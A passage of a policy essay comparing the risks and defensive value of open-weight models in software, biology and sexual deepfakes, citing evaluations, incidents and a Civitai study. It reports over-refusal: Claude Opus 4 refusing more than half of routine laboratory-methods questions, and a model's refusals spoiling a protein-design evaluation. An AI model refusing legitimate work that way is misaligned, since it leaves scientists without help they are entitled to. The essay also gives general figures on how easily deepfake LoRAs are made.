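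All of this shows that the safeguards are weak, but it shows much less about what a person could do with the answers. Some people are trying to find that out. Anthropic banned and reported customers after discovering that they had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News. If those customers had run an open-weight model themselves, no company could have noticed.

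A developer can filter virology out of a model's training data, but someone else may later train the model on it. NTIA cites a warning from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security that less than a month after the release of Evo, an open model that works with DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses. The purpose may well have been medical, but the case shows how soon people can extend a biological model beyond what its developer put into it.

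The evidence so far doesn't show that open weights let a beginner make a dangerous virus. The evidence about trained people is much weaker, and a trial in which trained biologists use current models would be more informative than another written exam. Until somebody runs one, the case for caution rests mainly on how much harm a pandemic could do.

### Which biological defenders need a hazardous model

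Most people who defend against disease don't need a model with hazardous abilities, such as helping to make a virus spread more easily. Hospitals want help with diagnosis, epidemiologists with forecasting, and vaccine factories with production. All of them benefit from a model that is good at general biology.

The exceptions are laboratories that study the most dangerous pathogens, DNA suppliers that want to test their screening, and evaluators like SecureBio. These defenders are few, unlike the owners of vulnerable software, and a provider could start identifying them from the American government's existing register of laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens.

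SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 shows that such access is practical. OpenAI let SecureBio's experts use two unreleased versions for a week without the content filter, while keeping the weights. But as with Daybreak Blue, the model itself still refused requests, and it refused so many in SecureBio's protein design test that the evaluators could conclude little from the rest. Approved laboratories would need a version trained to refuse less.

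Ordinary biologists also have a fair complaint about refusals. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of SecureBio's questions on methods that any molecular biology laboratory uses. GPT-5.5 refused none of them, so a closed model doesn't have to be this restrictive. SecureBio has a separate set of 542 prompts that includes harmless questions a model ought to answer. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) presents another benchmark for how models recognise risk and refuse in biological research. People can use tests like these to hold developers to account for blocking too much as well as too little.

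Approving only a few laboratories could leave some outbreaks poorly served. An outbreak can begin in a country whose laboratories the provider doesn't serve, and an American order could suddenly cut off foreign laboratories, as the suspension of Fable 5 did. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that approved laboratories abroad keep their access, or by licensing them local copies. Publishing the weights would solve the access problem completely, but it would not shorten clinical trials or build factories, which are what most people would be waiting for. I expect vetted access to weaken defence much less in the hazardous part of biology than it does in cybersecurity.

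### Models made to imitate real people

Sexual deepfakes are already causing harm. A deepfake is a realistic synthetic image of an identifiable person, and people have been making them with published weights since at least 2022.

*Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), found 34,439 derivative models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. The researchers also labelled a smaller sample from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand. It contained 2,083 deepfake models, 96% of which depicted women.

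Most of these models are LoRAs, small files of extra weights that adjust a large image model without changing the original. Some uploaders said they had needed only 20 photographs of the person. According to one tutorial, someone could make a model in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a keen gamer might own. The targets therefore include people who are hardly famous. One person depicted by a "Celebrity" model had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

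The study doesn't show how many sexual images people made. Only 14.5% of the Civitai models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons. Download counts also include people who download many models and leave out everything that circulates privately. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, which examined over 230,000 models on Civitai, also reports a significant number meant to imitate real people and a disproportionate rise in sexual content.

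People could make sexual deepfakes with Photoshop long before open image models existed, but the timing of model uploads gives some idea of the risk that open models add. Black Forest Labs released its open image model Flux in August 2024, and uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai jumped that month. By December, 44% of the new Flux LoRAs on Civitai were deepfakes. Closed image generators have filters that make them harder to misuse in this way.

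Making sexual deepfakes has since become even easier. In July 2026, the non-profit AI Forensics reported that seven of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face produced fake nudes without any attempt to get around safeguards, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. These tools edit an existing picture, so the user doesn't have to train anything.

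### What detection can't repair

Access to image generators does help people who build detectors for fake images. Training a detector takes large numbers of fakes, and with the weights, developers can make as many as they like, including with the newest derivative models.

A good detector prevents harm that depends on deception. If a bank can tell that a video of its chief executive ordering a transfer is fake, it won't send the money. But a sexual deepfake can humiliate someone even when everybody who sees it knows it is fake. Detection may help the victim prove to a school or an employer that the picture is fake, and help a website find and delete copies. By then her classmates or colleagues have seen it, and having the same generator would not help her.

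Hosting sites can do more, because they can act before anyone makes the image. Civitai attributed its 2025 ban on models of real people partly to new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media later found about 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face, far fewer than the 34,000 Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so the ban probably made them harder to find. Nobody knows how many remain on private disks. Deleting the underlying image models is less promising. Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face after Runway removed its copy.

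Hawkins and colleagues recommend that hosting sites require evidence of consent before they accept a model of a real person, and ban uploaders who break the rules. Bans could be effective because a small group uploads many of these models, including one user who had uploaded 975. A ban on all open image models would be much harder to justify. In the hand-labelled sample, about 7% of Stable Diffusion derivatives and 29% of Flux derivatives were deepfakes, and people use the rest for art, animation, advertising and many other purposes.

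### The three fields compared

The argument that defenders need the capabilities attackers have is strongest for software that updates itself. In biology it applies to a few specialists, and it hardly applies to victims of sexual deepfakes.

| | Software | Biology | Sexual deepfakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of repair | Days or weeks for a browser, years or never for some devices | About 11 months to the first Covid-19 vaccines, and longer for most of the world | A site can delete a picture quickly, but nobody can undo its having been seen |
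| Who must act | The developer, then every owner who doesn't get updates automatically | Regulators, manufacturers, health services and the public | Hosting sites, social networks and the police |
| Do defenders need the same model? | Often, to find new flaws or rehearse strong attacks | Only some laboratories, DNA suppliers and evaluators | Builders of detectors may, but the person depicted does not |
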